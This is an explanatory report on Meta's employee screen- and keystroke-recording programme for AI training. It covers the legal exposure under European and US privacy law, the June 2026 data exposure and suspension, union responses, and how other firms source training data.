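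The employee could now send Meta a subject access request, which would oblige the company to disclose what data it holds on them and its legal basis for holding it. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* recommends such requests to Irish workers and notes that if someone later complains, the DPC will want to see the employer's written impact assessment.

Meta might have a valid defence if it said it could not look anyone up, because the GDPR relaxes the rights of access and deletion when a company can't tell whose data it has. But the person may supply details that identify their data. The employee here knows the date and the exact words, and Meta could search the recordings for them. If Meta had built the database so that nobody could run such a search, it would have to explain why it chose a design that stops people from exercising a legal right.

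Deletion is harder once training has begun. Open Rights Group (2024), a British campaign group, wrote in a complaint about Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts that Meta itself considered the process irreversible and could not honour the right to be forgotten once the data had gone into its AI. The recording can still be deleted, but removing one knee operation from a model's billions of parameters would in practice mean retraining the model without it. Zuckerberg said in April that Meta was already feeding what it collected into a model, so the Dublin employee may well face this problem.

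Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking these rules, though they rarely impose fines close to that limit. For Meta, the maximum would be about $8 billion, based on its 2025 revenue.

A perfectly anonymous version of MCI would avoid most of these problems, which some critics see as a flaw in the law. Li Andersson, a Finnish member of the European Parliament who chairs its employment committee, told Carolan that privacy was "woefully insufficient" as the basis for digital rules at work. She said Meta was less interested in how individual workers behave than in "pooling together the labor of workers" to train its systems. In December 2025, the Parliament voted 451 to 45 for her committee's proposals on managing workers by algorithm, but they mostly concern decisions such as hiring and firing. They would give workers more say over AI systems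 at work but no share in the value of their data.

### US wiretap law

American employees had no equivalent of the GDPR to invoke. The closest federal law is the Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986. It forbids using a device to intercept the contents of a message, and victims can sue for damages of $10,000 or more.

One party's consent is normally enough to make intercepting a conversation lawful. Meta's staff had agreed to monitoring and kept using their laptops after the April memo, which most courts would regard as consent. An American employee's consent also covers messages from a colleague in Dublin who never consented.

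An employee's best answer is that consent has limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman had accepted that her employer would monitor her sales calls, but it also listened when a friend called her about a job interview. A federal appeals court held that her consent to monitoring of sales calls did not extend to the personal call. A Meta employee could likewise argue that consent to security checks does not cover AI training. But Meta announced the new purpose in April, which weakens the argument for anything it recorded afterwards. In the July lawsuit over the layoffs, 26 employees allege that at least some teams got no consent prompt, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*.

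The word "intercept" in the Wiretap Act is another obstacle. Many courts apply it only to messages in transit, and a screenshot usually shows a message that has already arrived. In 2004, a federal judge in California dismissed charges against a man who had attached a keystroke recorder to an office computer, because the keystrokes were only travelling from the keyboard to the machine. An employee suing over MCI under the Act would probably lose.

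California's Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter than the federal statute and generally requires everyone's consent. It might most help an outsider, such as a friend who wrote to an employee's personal Gmail account and had never heard of MCI, though that friend would still have to deal with the argument about transit. The claim is plausible, since the *Canady v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026) uses both statutes against Meta over data from its AI glasses.

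### Notice laws in New York and elsewhere

New York requires employers to tell new staff in writing that they may monitor phone calls, email and internet use. Employers must also obtain an acknowledgement and display the notice where staff can see it. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws.

These laws would have given a Meta employee in New York very little protection. An employer has to disclose that it may monitor employees, but not why or how it will use the results. The general notice that Meta's staff accept on joining might therefore have covered MCI, even for those who joined before the tool existed. The missing consent prompt alleged in the July lawsuit would not by itself break the New York rule, because the notice is due at hiring, not each time the employer installs a new tool. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty is $500 for a first violation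 and $3,000 for a third.

### The Californian rights in the petition

*Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* relied on California's privacy law, the only broad state privacy law that covers employees. They have had full rights under it since 2023. The petition named two acts, but the second only amends the first, as the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* explains. Only California residents have these rights, so a signer living in Seattle or New York could not have used them.

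| Right | What a Californian employee might have obtained | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| To know | A copy of the recordings, and Meta's reasons for making them | Meta says it can't look up one person's data |
| To delete | Removal of the employee's own keystrokes and screenshots | Exceptions, including one for internal uses that people would expect |
| To correct | Very little | A log of clicks is seldom wrong |
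| To limit | An end to unnecessary uses of sensitive data, such as health details or immigration status | It does not apply if the company isn't using the data to infer things about people |

The right to know would have been the most useful, because it could have settled the argument about what MCI captured. An employee could have requested the recordings and checked whether they included clipboard contents. But the "dissociated" answer matters in California too, because a company need not reconnect data to a person if it does not keep the data in identifiable form. To count as deidentified, data must not be reasonably linkable to a particular person, and a screen full of names and messages would often fail that test.

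It was also unclear for some time whether people could find out if a company was training AI on their information, and UCLA Law (2024) urged California's privacy agency to clarify which rule, if any, allowed this. That autumn California amended the law to confirm that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of producing it. The amendment helps people if a model can repeat their medical details, but not if their recorded scrolling only made the model slightly better at that task.

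The right to delete covers only information that a company collected from the person asking, a gap that Consumer Reports (2024) criticises in connection with data brokers. It would cover an employee's own typing, but probably not a manager's email about that employee if it was recorded on the manager's laptop.

The right to limit is less suited to MCI than it looks. The law counts the contents of email as sensitive unless the company was the intended recipient, so a message from a doctor to an employee's Gmail arguably qualifies. But Meta could point to the exception for data that a company does not use to infer a person's characteristics. It told Carolan that it used the recordings only to train its models.

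California also imposes duties on companies that apply even when no employee makes a request. By the time a company collects data about its staff, it must tell them what the data is for and how long it will keep it, or how it will decide how long. It must use the data in ways that are proportionate and compatible with what people would expect, a rule similar to Europe's purpose limitation but looser. Since January 2026, it must also complete a written risk assessment before starting most new uses of sensitive information. That assessment is the closest California law comes to the review the petitioners had asked to see, but employees have no right to read it. They also can't sue over most violations, so they depend on the privacy agency or the attorney general to act.

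### Complaints, lawsuits and regulators

By early December 2026, no enforcement action over MCI by California's privacy agency had turned up, and neither had a complaint about it from noyb, despite Sardeli's criticism in May. The group had already complained to the DPC about Meta's plan to train AI on users' data, alleging breaches of the rules on legal basis, sensitive data, deletion and objection, among others (noyb, 2024).

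In October, noyb brought five complaints about the tracking of people who train AI. The complaints are against Scale AI, in which Meta owns 49 percent, and don't concern Meta's employees. Noyb alleges that Scale let TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook track freelancers on its Outlier platform through advertising pixels, small pieces of code that report a visitor's activity. Rijo (2026) notes in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale has no base in the EU, so regulators in four countries will have to decide whether they can fine it.

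The July lawsuit is the only private case found so far that involves MCI. Fortune (2026) reports that the employees object to Meta's use of the monitoring data, AI-usage dashboards and algorithm-assisted performance rankings. Their complaint has 21 counts, and the federal laws HRD America names from it concern medical leave, disability, pregnancy and discrimination. The plaintiffs cite the recording as evidence of how Meta picked people, but they have not asked the court to stop it. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions.

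Judge William Orrick refused to block the dismissals immediately, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He found "serious questions" about the merits, but thought money could make up for most of the harm if the employees won. He left open an exception for four people on Meta-sponsored visas, who might have to leave the country, and ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected them.

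The individual claims will go to arbitration because Meta's employment agreements require it. Under the same clause, employees would probably have to bring wiretap claims individually before a private arbitrator. Outsiders whose messages MCI recorded have signed no such agreement, so a class action would more likely come from them.

In Ireland, Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said in May that it was "essential" for the Data Protection Commission (DPC) to investigate MCI. The DPC had not opened a formal investigation by 1 June, and no sign of one has turned up since. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's report on AI supervision, came out in September but covers only 2021 to 2025.

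The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, bears directly on MCI but does not mention it. The statement concerns agents that users connect to their own email and messaging accounts. Several global technology companies, which the DPC does not name, had planned to train models on what such agents found there, but have now promised not to. The DPC called training on private communications a serious intrusion that "is not compliant with the GDPR". It was especially concerned about people who write to someone who uses an agent without knowing that the agent can read their messages.

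The Dublin employee is in a similar position, although Meta had at least notified its staff abroad. Meta could argue that the cases differ because a work chat is less private than a personal account and an employer has some right to see it. That would be a reasonable argument if the message were about the Lisbon launch, but a poor one if it were about a knee operation.

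## Concessions, exposed data and suspension, June 2026

Meta made its first changes to MCI on Tuesday, 2 June, six weeks after the announcement, without an order from any court or regulator. Stephane Kasriel, the vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote to staff that they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions. *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) quotes his explanation that "we have heard your concerns about personal data on work devices, battery life", and about control over when the software was capturing.

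### The memo of 2 June

The 30-minute pause was for moments when an employee wanted to "check something personal", according to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program*. Recording then resumed automatically, so an employee would have had to press the button 16 times to keep it off for an eight-hour day. Before Meta approved this temporary pause, some employees had already been avoiding MCI without permission, in some cases by disabling it in their device settings, as Heise's *After protests* reports.

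Kasriel also wrote that his team had made "several optimizations" to reduce battery drain. Paul connects these changes with the complaints about home internet use. One fix may have helped with both, since uploading less data also uses less power.

Engadget lists three groups who could expect a full exemption: remote workers with too little bandwidth, people who dealt with "sensitive" material, and people who often worked where they couldn't keep a laptop plugged in. They had to apply, and Meta offered no general opt-out, according to People Matters' *Meta adds 30-minute pause option to employee tracking programme after backlash*. Objecting to being recorded was not among the listed grounds.

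The exemption for sensitive material was sensible but would have worked badly, because it covered only the exempt person's laptop, and most sensitive conversations involve two people. If an exempt human resources manager messaged an engineer about the engineer's medical leave, the engineer's laptop would still record both sides of the chat. The engineer could prevent this only by pausing the software before the message arrived.

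Heise describes Meta as expanding existing exemptions. If so, some people were already exempt in April and May, when Bosworth was telling staff that they could not opt out on a work laptop. That would make the petitioners' claim about an opt-out for executives more plausible, but would not prove it.

Kasriel conceded very little on privacy, writing that Meta remained "confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch". According to Heise, Meta also told staff that it would summarise their activity instead of recording the exact words they typed, and that only a few engineers could access the raw data.

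Bosworth later gave a different reason for the concessions, telling Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, in an interview that MCI had been collecting too much of the same thing. "Variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing", he said, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. He said this was why Meta had expanded the opt-outs "a couple of weeks" after the launch and given employees an "infinite pause".

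Bosworth is probably right about the data. Microsoft's researchers also found that variety in the software mattered more than the number of recordings. But an engineer who presses pause removes recordings without adding variety, so this explains how Meta could allow pauses without losing much useful data, but not why it decided to allow them. Kasriel's memo, written at the time, gives the employees' complaints as the reason. Bosworth also gets the timing wrong, since the memo came six weeks after the announcement. Employees could pause indefinitely only by renewing the pause every half hour.

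### Why the organisers did not accept the offer

The organisers did not soften the petition after the memo. Meeting its demand would still have meant scrapping MCI.

The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* gives the protesters' reasons. It rejects any approach to AI that relies on "intrusive, coercive, non-consensual data collection". Under the June rules, Meta still recorded everyone by default and decided whose reasons for an exemption were good enough. Employees using the pause button had to refuse again every 30 minutes, whereas they could have refused once if Meta had asked for their consent.

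The petitioners had also called Meta's safeguards vague, and Kasriel's mention of several layers of risk review did not clarify them. The pause button did not help people abroad who wrote to Meta's US staff, because they had no recorder to pause. The employee in Dublin with the knee operation depended on the colleague in California to remember to pause the recording.

The organisers gave up nothing by keeping their full demand, because Meta had not made the pause conditional on their agreement. There was still a case for flexibility, since the pause dealt with a common practical worry, that MCI would record someone looking at a bank statement at lunchtime, and the organisers might have used it as a first step towards a permanent right to opt out. But they also had reason not to settle for a less intrusive MCI, because Zuckerberg had told staff at a company-wide meeting that if the programme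 worked, "we'll probably do more things like it", Engadget reported.

### The exposed tables

By 22 June, an employee had filed a SEV, Meta's term for a serious incident report, because everyone at the company could access the data collected through MCI. Reuters saw the internal documents. According to an internal notice, the exposed employee data was spread across 45,000 Hive tables.

Hive is software for storing and searching very large amounts of data, which Facebook's engineers built in the late 2000s. A Hive table looks like a spreadsheet, with named columns and a row for each event, but it can have billions of rows, and Hive keeps them in files spread over many machines. A table of chat messages might have columns for the time, the app and the text. An employee with permission to read it could search the whole table with one line:

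`SELECT text FROM chat_log WHERE text LIKE '%knee operation%'`

(The table and its name are invented.) An open Hive table is more worrying than an unlocked filing cabinet because someone could find private information without reading through other people's messages.

The number of tables says little about the amount of data, because processing multiplies them. Engineers might turn a raw log into a cleaned version, then a version divided into tasks, then one with a written goal for each task. With the 200 apps on Meta's list, 15 kinds of record and 15 stages of processing, a separate table for each combination would give

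$$200 \times 15 \times 15 = 45{,}000$$

Only the number of apps comes from Meta. Ynet's *Meta’s AI employee surveillance backfires, exposing workers’ sensitive data* gives 45,000 as the number of tables in all of Meta's database systems, which is probably a misreading of the notice.

The notice listed "full prompts and transcriptions", private conversations, "people & performance data" and "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)". Prompts are what people type into an AI tool, and a manager's could include a draft performance review. The transcriptions are harder to explain because Meta had not described MCI as recording speech. They may have come from meetings that other software had transcribed. The ratings look like labels for how sensitive each piece of data was. If so, they would have helped anyone looking through the tables find the most sensitive data.

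The reference to "full prompts" also appears to conflict with the assurance, given less than three weeks earlier, that Meta would summarise activity instead of recording exact words. The tables may have held older recordings, or the assurance may not have covered prompts. Either way, an employee who relied on it would have misunderstood what Meta was storing.

Meta classified the incident as SEV 2. *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) reports that the company's scale runs from 0, the most severe, to 5. Business Insider corrected the article because its first version got the scale wrong. SEV 2 is therefore the third-highest of six levels, though Ynet wrongly calls it the second-highest.

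### How the data got there

Business Insider broke the news on the Monday, and Meta confirmed the same day that it was pausing MCI while it investigated. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said the company had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed by Meta employees". A source told Reuters that the software was still recording that afternoon, and Meta said the pause would take time to reach everyone.

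One employee wrote in an internal group, "I am incensed". Rollet and Dixit report that the same person saw no evidence of malicious access but was frustrated that Meta had not locked down the data "as originally promised". Another posted a picture of a character from the television comedy *The Office* holding a sign that read "0 days since our last nonsense".

Bosworth had promised that the data would be "tightly controlled". He now admitted to employees that the implementation had fallen short of the standards in MCI's privacy review, according to Futurism, which credits WIRED. This was much more useful than his answers in April, because it implies that there had been a review, as he had always said, and that the reviewers had set requirements. But a review protects people only if someone checks that engineers have built what it requires, and at Meta an employee caught the problem and filed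 an incident report. Kasriel had expressed confidence in the launch protections 20 days earlier.

In the Atlantic interview, filmed in late June and released in July, Bosworth said that only a handful of people could access the original data, but that a researcher who worked with it at a later stage "had put it in a place it wasn't supposed to go". The data was by then in a "transformed state". Meta did not suspect foul play and was "locking the whole thing down" until it knew what had happened.

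Stan calls the exposure a permissions problem, which is consistent with this account. Engineers can set access for a whole group of Hive tables at once, so one researcher could have exposed thousands of them by writing the output of an automated process to a location that all staff could read. If that is what happened, the access restrictions on the raw recordings may have worked as Meta intended, but they did not cover the copies that are always made when training a model.

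Employees had complained in May that Meta stored the recordings unencrypted. But encryption might not have prevented this exposure, because a researcher has to decrypt data to process it, and the security of the processed version depends on where it is stored.

### Who could read the data and who did

Every employee could apparently have read the exposed data, though that doesn't mean anyone did. Meta could check who had access by looking at the permission settings, but only a log of searches made while the tables were open could show whether anyone read the data.

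Clayton's statement is about the second question, and it was weak evidence on 22 June because the investigation had only just begun. The word "improperly" also narrows what it covers. An analyst who opened one of the tables during ordinary work, without knowing what was in it, might have read a colleague's messages without necessarily doing anything improper. At least one person must have seen some of the tables' contents, or at least their descriptions, to report what was in them.

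Meta had about 67,500 employees after the layoffs. If each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of looking through the tables while they were open, three or four people would have done so. If the chance were one in a million, probably nobody would have. The lower figure may be closer, since few people would have known that the tables existed, and even the incensed employee, who had no reason to protect Meta, saw no sign of malicious access. In its statement, Meta did not say how long the data had been open, which would greatly affect the estimate.

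Whether anyone viewed the exposed data matters most to individual employees. Someone whose manager had read their message about a job interview, for example, would have been harmed, though no such case has come to light. But Meta had promised all its employees "very tight access control", and it broke that promise whether or not anyone looked at the data.

Some accounts of the incident go beyond the evidence about what data was exposed. An employee commenting on the SEV asked for a deeper investigation and wrote, "I have accessed both personal tax and medical information through my work computer", adding that many thousands of colleagues had done the same. This was a good reason to investigate, because MCI could have recorded that information, but it did not show that the exposed tables contained it. Quartz nevertheless presents the comment as an employee's account of what the tables contained,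 and Ynet states as fact that medical and financial information was among the exposed data.

Bosworth's claim that there was "no breach" is true if a breach means that an outsider got in. The GDPR's definition is broader and covers any security failure that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it, even by accident and inside the company. If the tables contained messages from Meta's European staff, the incident could have counted as a breach under that definition.

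### How the petition's warnings held up

The petitioners had warned of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure" about six weeks earlier. They were right about the danger of disclosure and that the privacy safeguards Meta had described to them were insufficient. MCI had also collected private conversations and personnel data, as they expected. They had called it inevitable that MCI would store Social Security numbers or health records, but this remains unproven.

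Bosworth's admission that the implementation fell short of the standards set in the privacy review implies that somebody had done a review, though he did not say whether it was the "people data review" employees had asked about. Employees who took the complaint about a missing review to mean that Meta had skipped it altogether were therefore probably wrong. The failure was in some ways worse for Meta than skipping the review, because the company had evidently known what protection the data needed.

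Nothing in June supported the claim that executives had opted out because they lacked confidence in the safeguards. The incident was also irrelevant to the petition's main argument, which was about consent.

### Why Meta stopped recording

The data exposure almost certainly triggered the suspension. Meta kept recording through the petition, the flyers, the layoffs and the Reuters report of 29 May, then offered employees half-hour pauses. It suspended the whole programme on the day the exposure became public, and gave the investigation as its reason. Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* also concludes that Meta acted because of the leak, not because employees disliked being monitored. Without the exposure, MCI would very probably have been running on 23 June much as it had the week before.

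Meta could have closed the tables without stopping the recording. It could have corrected the permissions, deleted the misplaced copies and kept collecting new data in the original, restricted store, and it might well have done so if MCI had been popular. Stopping was more cautious, and reasonable for a company that did not yet know where else its researchers had put copies, so it doesn't prove that the protest influenced Meta. Still, after two months of anger over MCI, Meta would have found it very hard to tell employees that their private conversations had been open to the whole company and that the recording would continue.

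The protest may also have helped bring the exposure to light, when it could otherwise have remained an internal incident. By June, employees had been asking for weeks who could open the recordings, and some had analysed the log files themselves. Whoever filed the SEV may have had nothing to do with the petition, but was working among colleagues unusually alert to this kind of problem. Someone also gave Business Insider screenshots, which forced Meta to respond in public. It isn't known whether Meta had decided on the pause before reporters contacted it.

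Meta attributed the suspension to misplaced data, so it could resume the tracking without answering the petition's demand for consent. It needed only to find out what had happened and secure the tables, and Futurism reported that Meta was ready to resume once it had done so.

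## The suspended programme and recording by other employers, July to December 2026

When Meta announced the June suspension of MCI, it declined to say how long it would last, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta pauses employee activity tracking program over data security concerns* (2026). Two months after the suspension, Meta had still not restarted MCI, according to Business Insider. Business Standard, which relayed that report on 15 September, adds that Meta had not cancelled the programme and had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. It is unclear whether this changed before December.

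WIRED reported in June that Meta had already marked the security incident as closed, which probably means that engineers had locked the exposed tables. Meta planned a meeting for employees whose data might have been exposed, to discuss what had gone wrong, and Bosworth promised to share the findings. The fullest public account is still his interview with The Atlantic, which he filmed within days of the suspension, so it can't include anything Meta learned later.

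The meeting may contradict what Meta had told staff in May, that it had "dissociated" the recordings from their owners and could not look up any one person's data. If Meta invited only the people whose messages were in the open tables, it could evidently tell whose messages they were. But it may have invited everyone who had the recorder, which would be consistent with its earlier statement.

### What an optional programme would leave open

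Making MCI optional would address the complaint that employees had no way to refuse, but Meta has not described how the choice would work. Recording only employees who sign up is very different from recording everyone by default until they turn it off. Employees would also want to know whether their managers could see who had declined. With layoffs so recent, some might volunteer for fear of looking uncooperative.

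Volunteers would also record other people. Suppose that one in five employees agrees to take part, and that an employee who has refused writes in a group chat with five colleagues. If the colleagues decided independently, the chance that at least one of them is recording is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

So the person who refused would still have about two in three of their group chats recorded, although this estimate relies on an invented share of volunteers. Leaving chat and email off the list of apps would prevent most of this recording.

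None of this would satisfy the organisers, who rejected the half-hour pauses in June and demanded that Meta "scrap MCI entirely, immediately, forever", Business Standard reports.

### What became of the recordings

The suspension stopped new recordings but did not by itself delete the existing ones. According to Business Standard, Meta has not explained how it used those recordings or whether it trained any model on them. The company also does not appear to have said anything publicly about deleting them.

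They could be a very large collection. At ten short tasks a day from each of 10,000 employees, Meta would have gathered 4 million tasks over the 40 or so working days before the suspension, about 177 times as many as AgentNet contains. (The first two figures are invented.)

This suggests that the suspension harmed Meta less than it first appears. Bosworth argued that variety matters more than volume. If he is right, another two months of recording the same people using the same tools would add much less than the first two did. Meta would need fresh recordings when it changed its internal tools or introduced new ones, but a few volunteers could supply those. If the first nine weeks gave Meta most of what it wanted, it could leave MCI switched off for a long time, or make it optional, without losing much.

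Testing Meta's public models can't show outsiders whether the company used the recordings, because a model trained on synthetic data could also score well on ordinary software. An agent's ability to use Meta's internal tools would be stronger evidence, but only Meta's employees could test it.

Even if Meta wanted to delete all the recordings, doing so might not be simple. A company facing a lawsuit in the United States has to preserve evidence that is likely to be relevant. Because of the July lawsuit over the layoffs, Meta may have to keep at least the recordings of the 26 employees who sued and of the people who chose whom to lay off. That would justify storing some recordings with restricted access, but not using them to train AI.

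How Meta uses the recordings could also affect people at other companies. Carolan writes that Meta hoped to sell its agents to other employers. An office worker elsewhere might then compete with an agent trained at Meta, without having had a chance to object to the tracking software.

### The union campaigns in Britain

UTAW had hundreds of sign-ups among Meta's British employees by mid-June. No request for recognition or later membership figure has been found. Meta did not answer Bansal's questions about the organising that month.

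In September Meta made its access agreement with a different union, Prospect. A spokesperson told Kelly that the agreement built on discussions begun earlier in the year and gave interested employees "a straightforward way" to find out about membership. Meta also agreed to tell its British staff about their right to join a union (Collins, 2026, *Meta gives Prospect Union access to UK employees ahead of new deadline*).

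Meta's September agreement looks less generous because a union could soon have pursued access through the law anyway. Since 30 October 2026, any independent union has been able to request access to a workplace with at least 21 workers, in person and digitally, even if it has no members there. By signing before then, Meta could choose which union to deal with first. Mishcon de Reya's *The new trade union right of access* (2026) warns employers that they have little time to respond to the new right.

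Prospect was a natural partner because it already had members at Meta and about 50,000 of its members work in science and technology. Choosing it may still have been an attempt to sideline UTAW, which had campaigned against Meta's surveillance in much harsher language.

Lewis Silkin's *Trade union access rights new reforms confirmed* (2026) explains that an access agreement with one union, or even recognition of one, won't automatically stop another from getting access to the same workplace. UTAW could therefore ask Meta for the same access as Prospect. If Meta refused, the Central Arbitration Committee could decide.

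If Meta voluntarily recognised Prospect for a group of workers, UTAW could not normally force the company to recognise it for the same group too. Competition between the unions could also hurt both before Meta recognised either. If 800 employees were ready to join a union and split evenly between the two, neither would have the roughly 500 members it would normally need to apply for recognition on its own.

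UTAW had got further at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. Its British staff work for Safeguard Global, a company that employs people on behalf of foreign organisations. The union and Safeguard could not agree on whether the union should also represent managers, so the dispute went to the Central Arbitration Committee. The committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The staff group accused Safeguard of sending employees a misleading account of the talks.

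Meta could easily raise the same question about its engineering managers. The answer would matter a good deal, because each manager counted in the group increases the number of members a union needs.

### Organising in the United States

The American petition kept gaining signatures while the recording was suspended and had passed 1,800 by mid-September. But there is no clear evidence that the people behind it turned the campaign into a lasting organisation with members, officers and dues. Most of the unionised workers at Meta's US sites are security guards, cleaners, bus drivers and kitchen staff employed by subcontractors, and their unions don't bargain for Meta's engineers.

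By American standards, 1,800 is a large number of technology workers. According to Bansal, the largest tech unions in the country are the New York Times Tech Guild, with just over 700 members, and a group of about 2,100 at the University of California. Just under 6 percent of the industry's private-sector workers belong to a union. But signing a petition against one piece of software is a much smaller commitment than joining a union, and Meta's signers probably worked in many offices and jobs. The suspension also removed the most obvious reason for a new colleague to get involved.

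The Alphabet Workers Union, formed in 2021, is one model for keeping employees organised between disputes. It doesn't bargain for Google's staff as a whole, but it has campaigned for the company to offer voluntary exit packages before forcing anyone out, end quotas for performance ratings and protect workers on visas. Dan Freedman, a member, told Bansal that conversations about organising had doubled in a year. After Meta's May layoffs, the union's board urged technology workers elsewhere to organise, calling them "the people best positioned to do something about it", according to United Campus Workers of Georgia's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers*.

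Oracle's former employees started organising only after they lost their jobs. In April, more than 600 of them signed a letter asking the software company for more severance pay and longer health cover. They also claimed that Oracle had used them to train AI systems and then fired them. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. Bansal reports that they sent those too, and that anonymous human resources staff answered through a ticketing system, but the employees got no better terms.

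Their claim about AI training resembles the fear at Meta, but Bansal's account doesn't specify what data Oracle collected or whether it recorded anyone's screen. The account is better evidence of how widespread the suspicion had become than of a second programme like MCI.

### How other companies get examples of office work

Many employers already have some of the software needed for a programme like MCI. RTÉ cites a 2023 survey by Resume Builder, a careers website, in which 96 percent of US companies with remote staff used some kind of monitoring software. The figure is probably too high, since a careers website has an incentive to publish striking results. But products such as Hubstaff and Teramind do record keystrokes and take screenshots, and an employer that has used them for years may be tempted to train AI on the data.

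Most of those records would make poor training data, because they don't pair each action with the screen that came before it. An employer would have to change the software to fix that, and employees might not hear about the change if it came as an update to a program they had already accepted.

AI developers more often buy examples of office work from people outside the company. RTÉ reported that OpenAI, through Handshake AI, asked contractors for work files, including code repositories and files from their current jobs. Scale AI's Outlier platform pays specialists to write questions and judge a model's answers. Unlike MCI, neither arrangement is known to record people's screens.

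| | MCI | OpenAI through Handshake AI | Scale AI's Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | No opt-out at launch; pauses and some exemptions from June | The contractor decides what to upload, but a former employer may not have agreed | Freelancers sign up for the work |
| Pay | Nothing beyond the salary | Rate for the files not reported | Up to $120 an hour on medical projects |
| Scope | Clicks, keystrokes and screen content in more than 200 apps and websites | Finished work files and code | Written questions, and rankings of a model's answers |
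| Deletion | Meta told staff it could not delete one person's data | Contractors should remove confidential details first; later deletion not reported | Not reported |
| Objections | A petition with more than 1,800 signatures, and flyers | Not reported | Complaints by noyb about advertising trackers on the platform |

An upload could be unfair to others even if the OpenAI contractor who made it consented. A spreadsheet from a current job may contain colleagues' names, customers' details or salaries. An engineer who uploads a code repository from that job could lose it, while OpenAI would get the code. Removing confidential details also takes judgement, and a contractor paid by the file would have little reason to spend long on it.

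Outlier's terms come closer to informed consent. RTÉ reported that the platform had more than 700,000 contributors with advanced degrees. Other companies in the same market reportedly paid lawyers up to $130 an hour, medical fellows up to $450 and senior executives more than $500. A typical freelancer probably earns much less than these top rates.

They still give a rough idea of what it would cost to ask people first. Suppose that Meta paid 300 specialists $130 an hour to record and explain 100 hours of work each. The total is

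$$300 \times 100 \times \$130 = \$3.9 \text{ million}$$

or about 19 minutes of Meta's profit in early 2026. (The number of people and hours is invented.) Meta could have paid its own engineers a bonus of that size for volunteering, which would also have covered the internal tools that outside contractors can't open. So cost does not explain why Meta recorded everyone without asking. Speed might, because it is quicker to install software on thousands of laptops than to recruit people and check their work.

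AgentNet's recordings are the most similar to MCI's among those described publicly. AgentNet's annotators had agreed to be recorded, but they lost control of their recordings when they submitted them, because nobody can recall a public collection once others have downloaded it.

### Proposed rules on monitoring and AI training

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, uses the term "captured capital" for data that companies take from workers without giving them a real choice and then use to automate their jobs. Carolan applies the idea to MCI and argues that Meta treated the recordings as part of the job although they had a value of their own. Few of the rules under discussion in 2026 dealt with that value. Most concerned algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, direct, assess or dismiss people, and MCI, as Meta described it, did none of those things.

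Lawmakers in the United States were pressing for new limits on employer monitoring and algorithmic management when Meta suspended MCI, according to *Meta hits pause on AI-powered employee tracking after internal data leak* (Stephens, 2026). A limit on what employers may collect could have restricted MCI directly, but a rule that only required a person to review each dismissal would not have stopped the recording.

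The European Parliament's proposals of December 2025 have much the same gap. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, replied to them in March. It told Carolan that it was considering a Quality Jobs Act for the last quarter of 2026, which "may include" algorithmic management. In May the act was still only a plan for a draft, far from a law that employees could use.

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk and requires employers to tell staff before using one. RTÉ expected these duties to apply from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and wrote that a tool like Meta's would sit "squarely" in the high-risk category if a company used it in Ireland. The date was uncertain, because the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties, to December 2027 at the latest. "Squarely" is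 also too strong, because Meta said MCI did not evaluate the people it monitored, and a program that logs clicks to train a model later may not be an AI system at all. RTÉ's reading would be much more convincing if Meta had used the recordings to rank its staff.

The proposal that deals most directly with training data, the Commission's digital omnibus, would loosen the rules. This package of amendments to EU technology laws would state in the GDPR that a company may rely on its legitimate interests to develop AI, unless people's own interests outweigh them. It would also give some leeway to companies that tried to keep sensitive data out of a training set but later find some there. That could help an employer whose screenshots had captured a message about a knee operation.

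A Commission spokesperson told Carolan that the package would "further clarify" how companies may use data to train AI. Li Andersson, the Finnish member of the Parliament, said it could gut workers' digital rights "in one swift stroke". Her fear is reasonable, though the text includes an unconditional right to object to this kind of training. But the employee in Dublin could use that right only after learning that a colleague's laptop in California had recorded the message.
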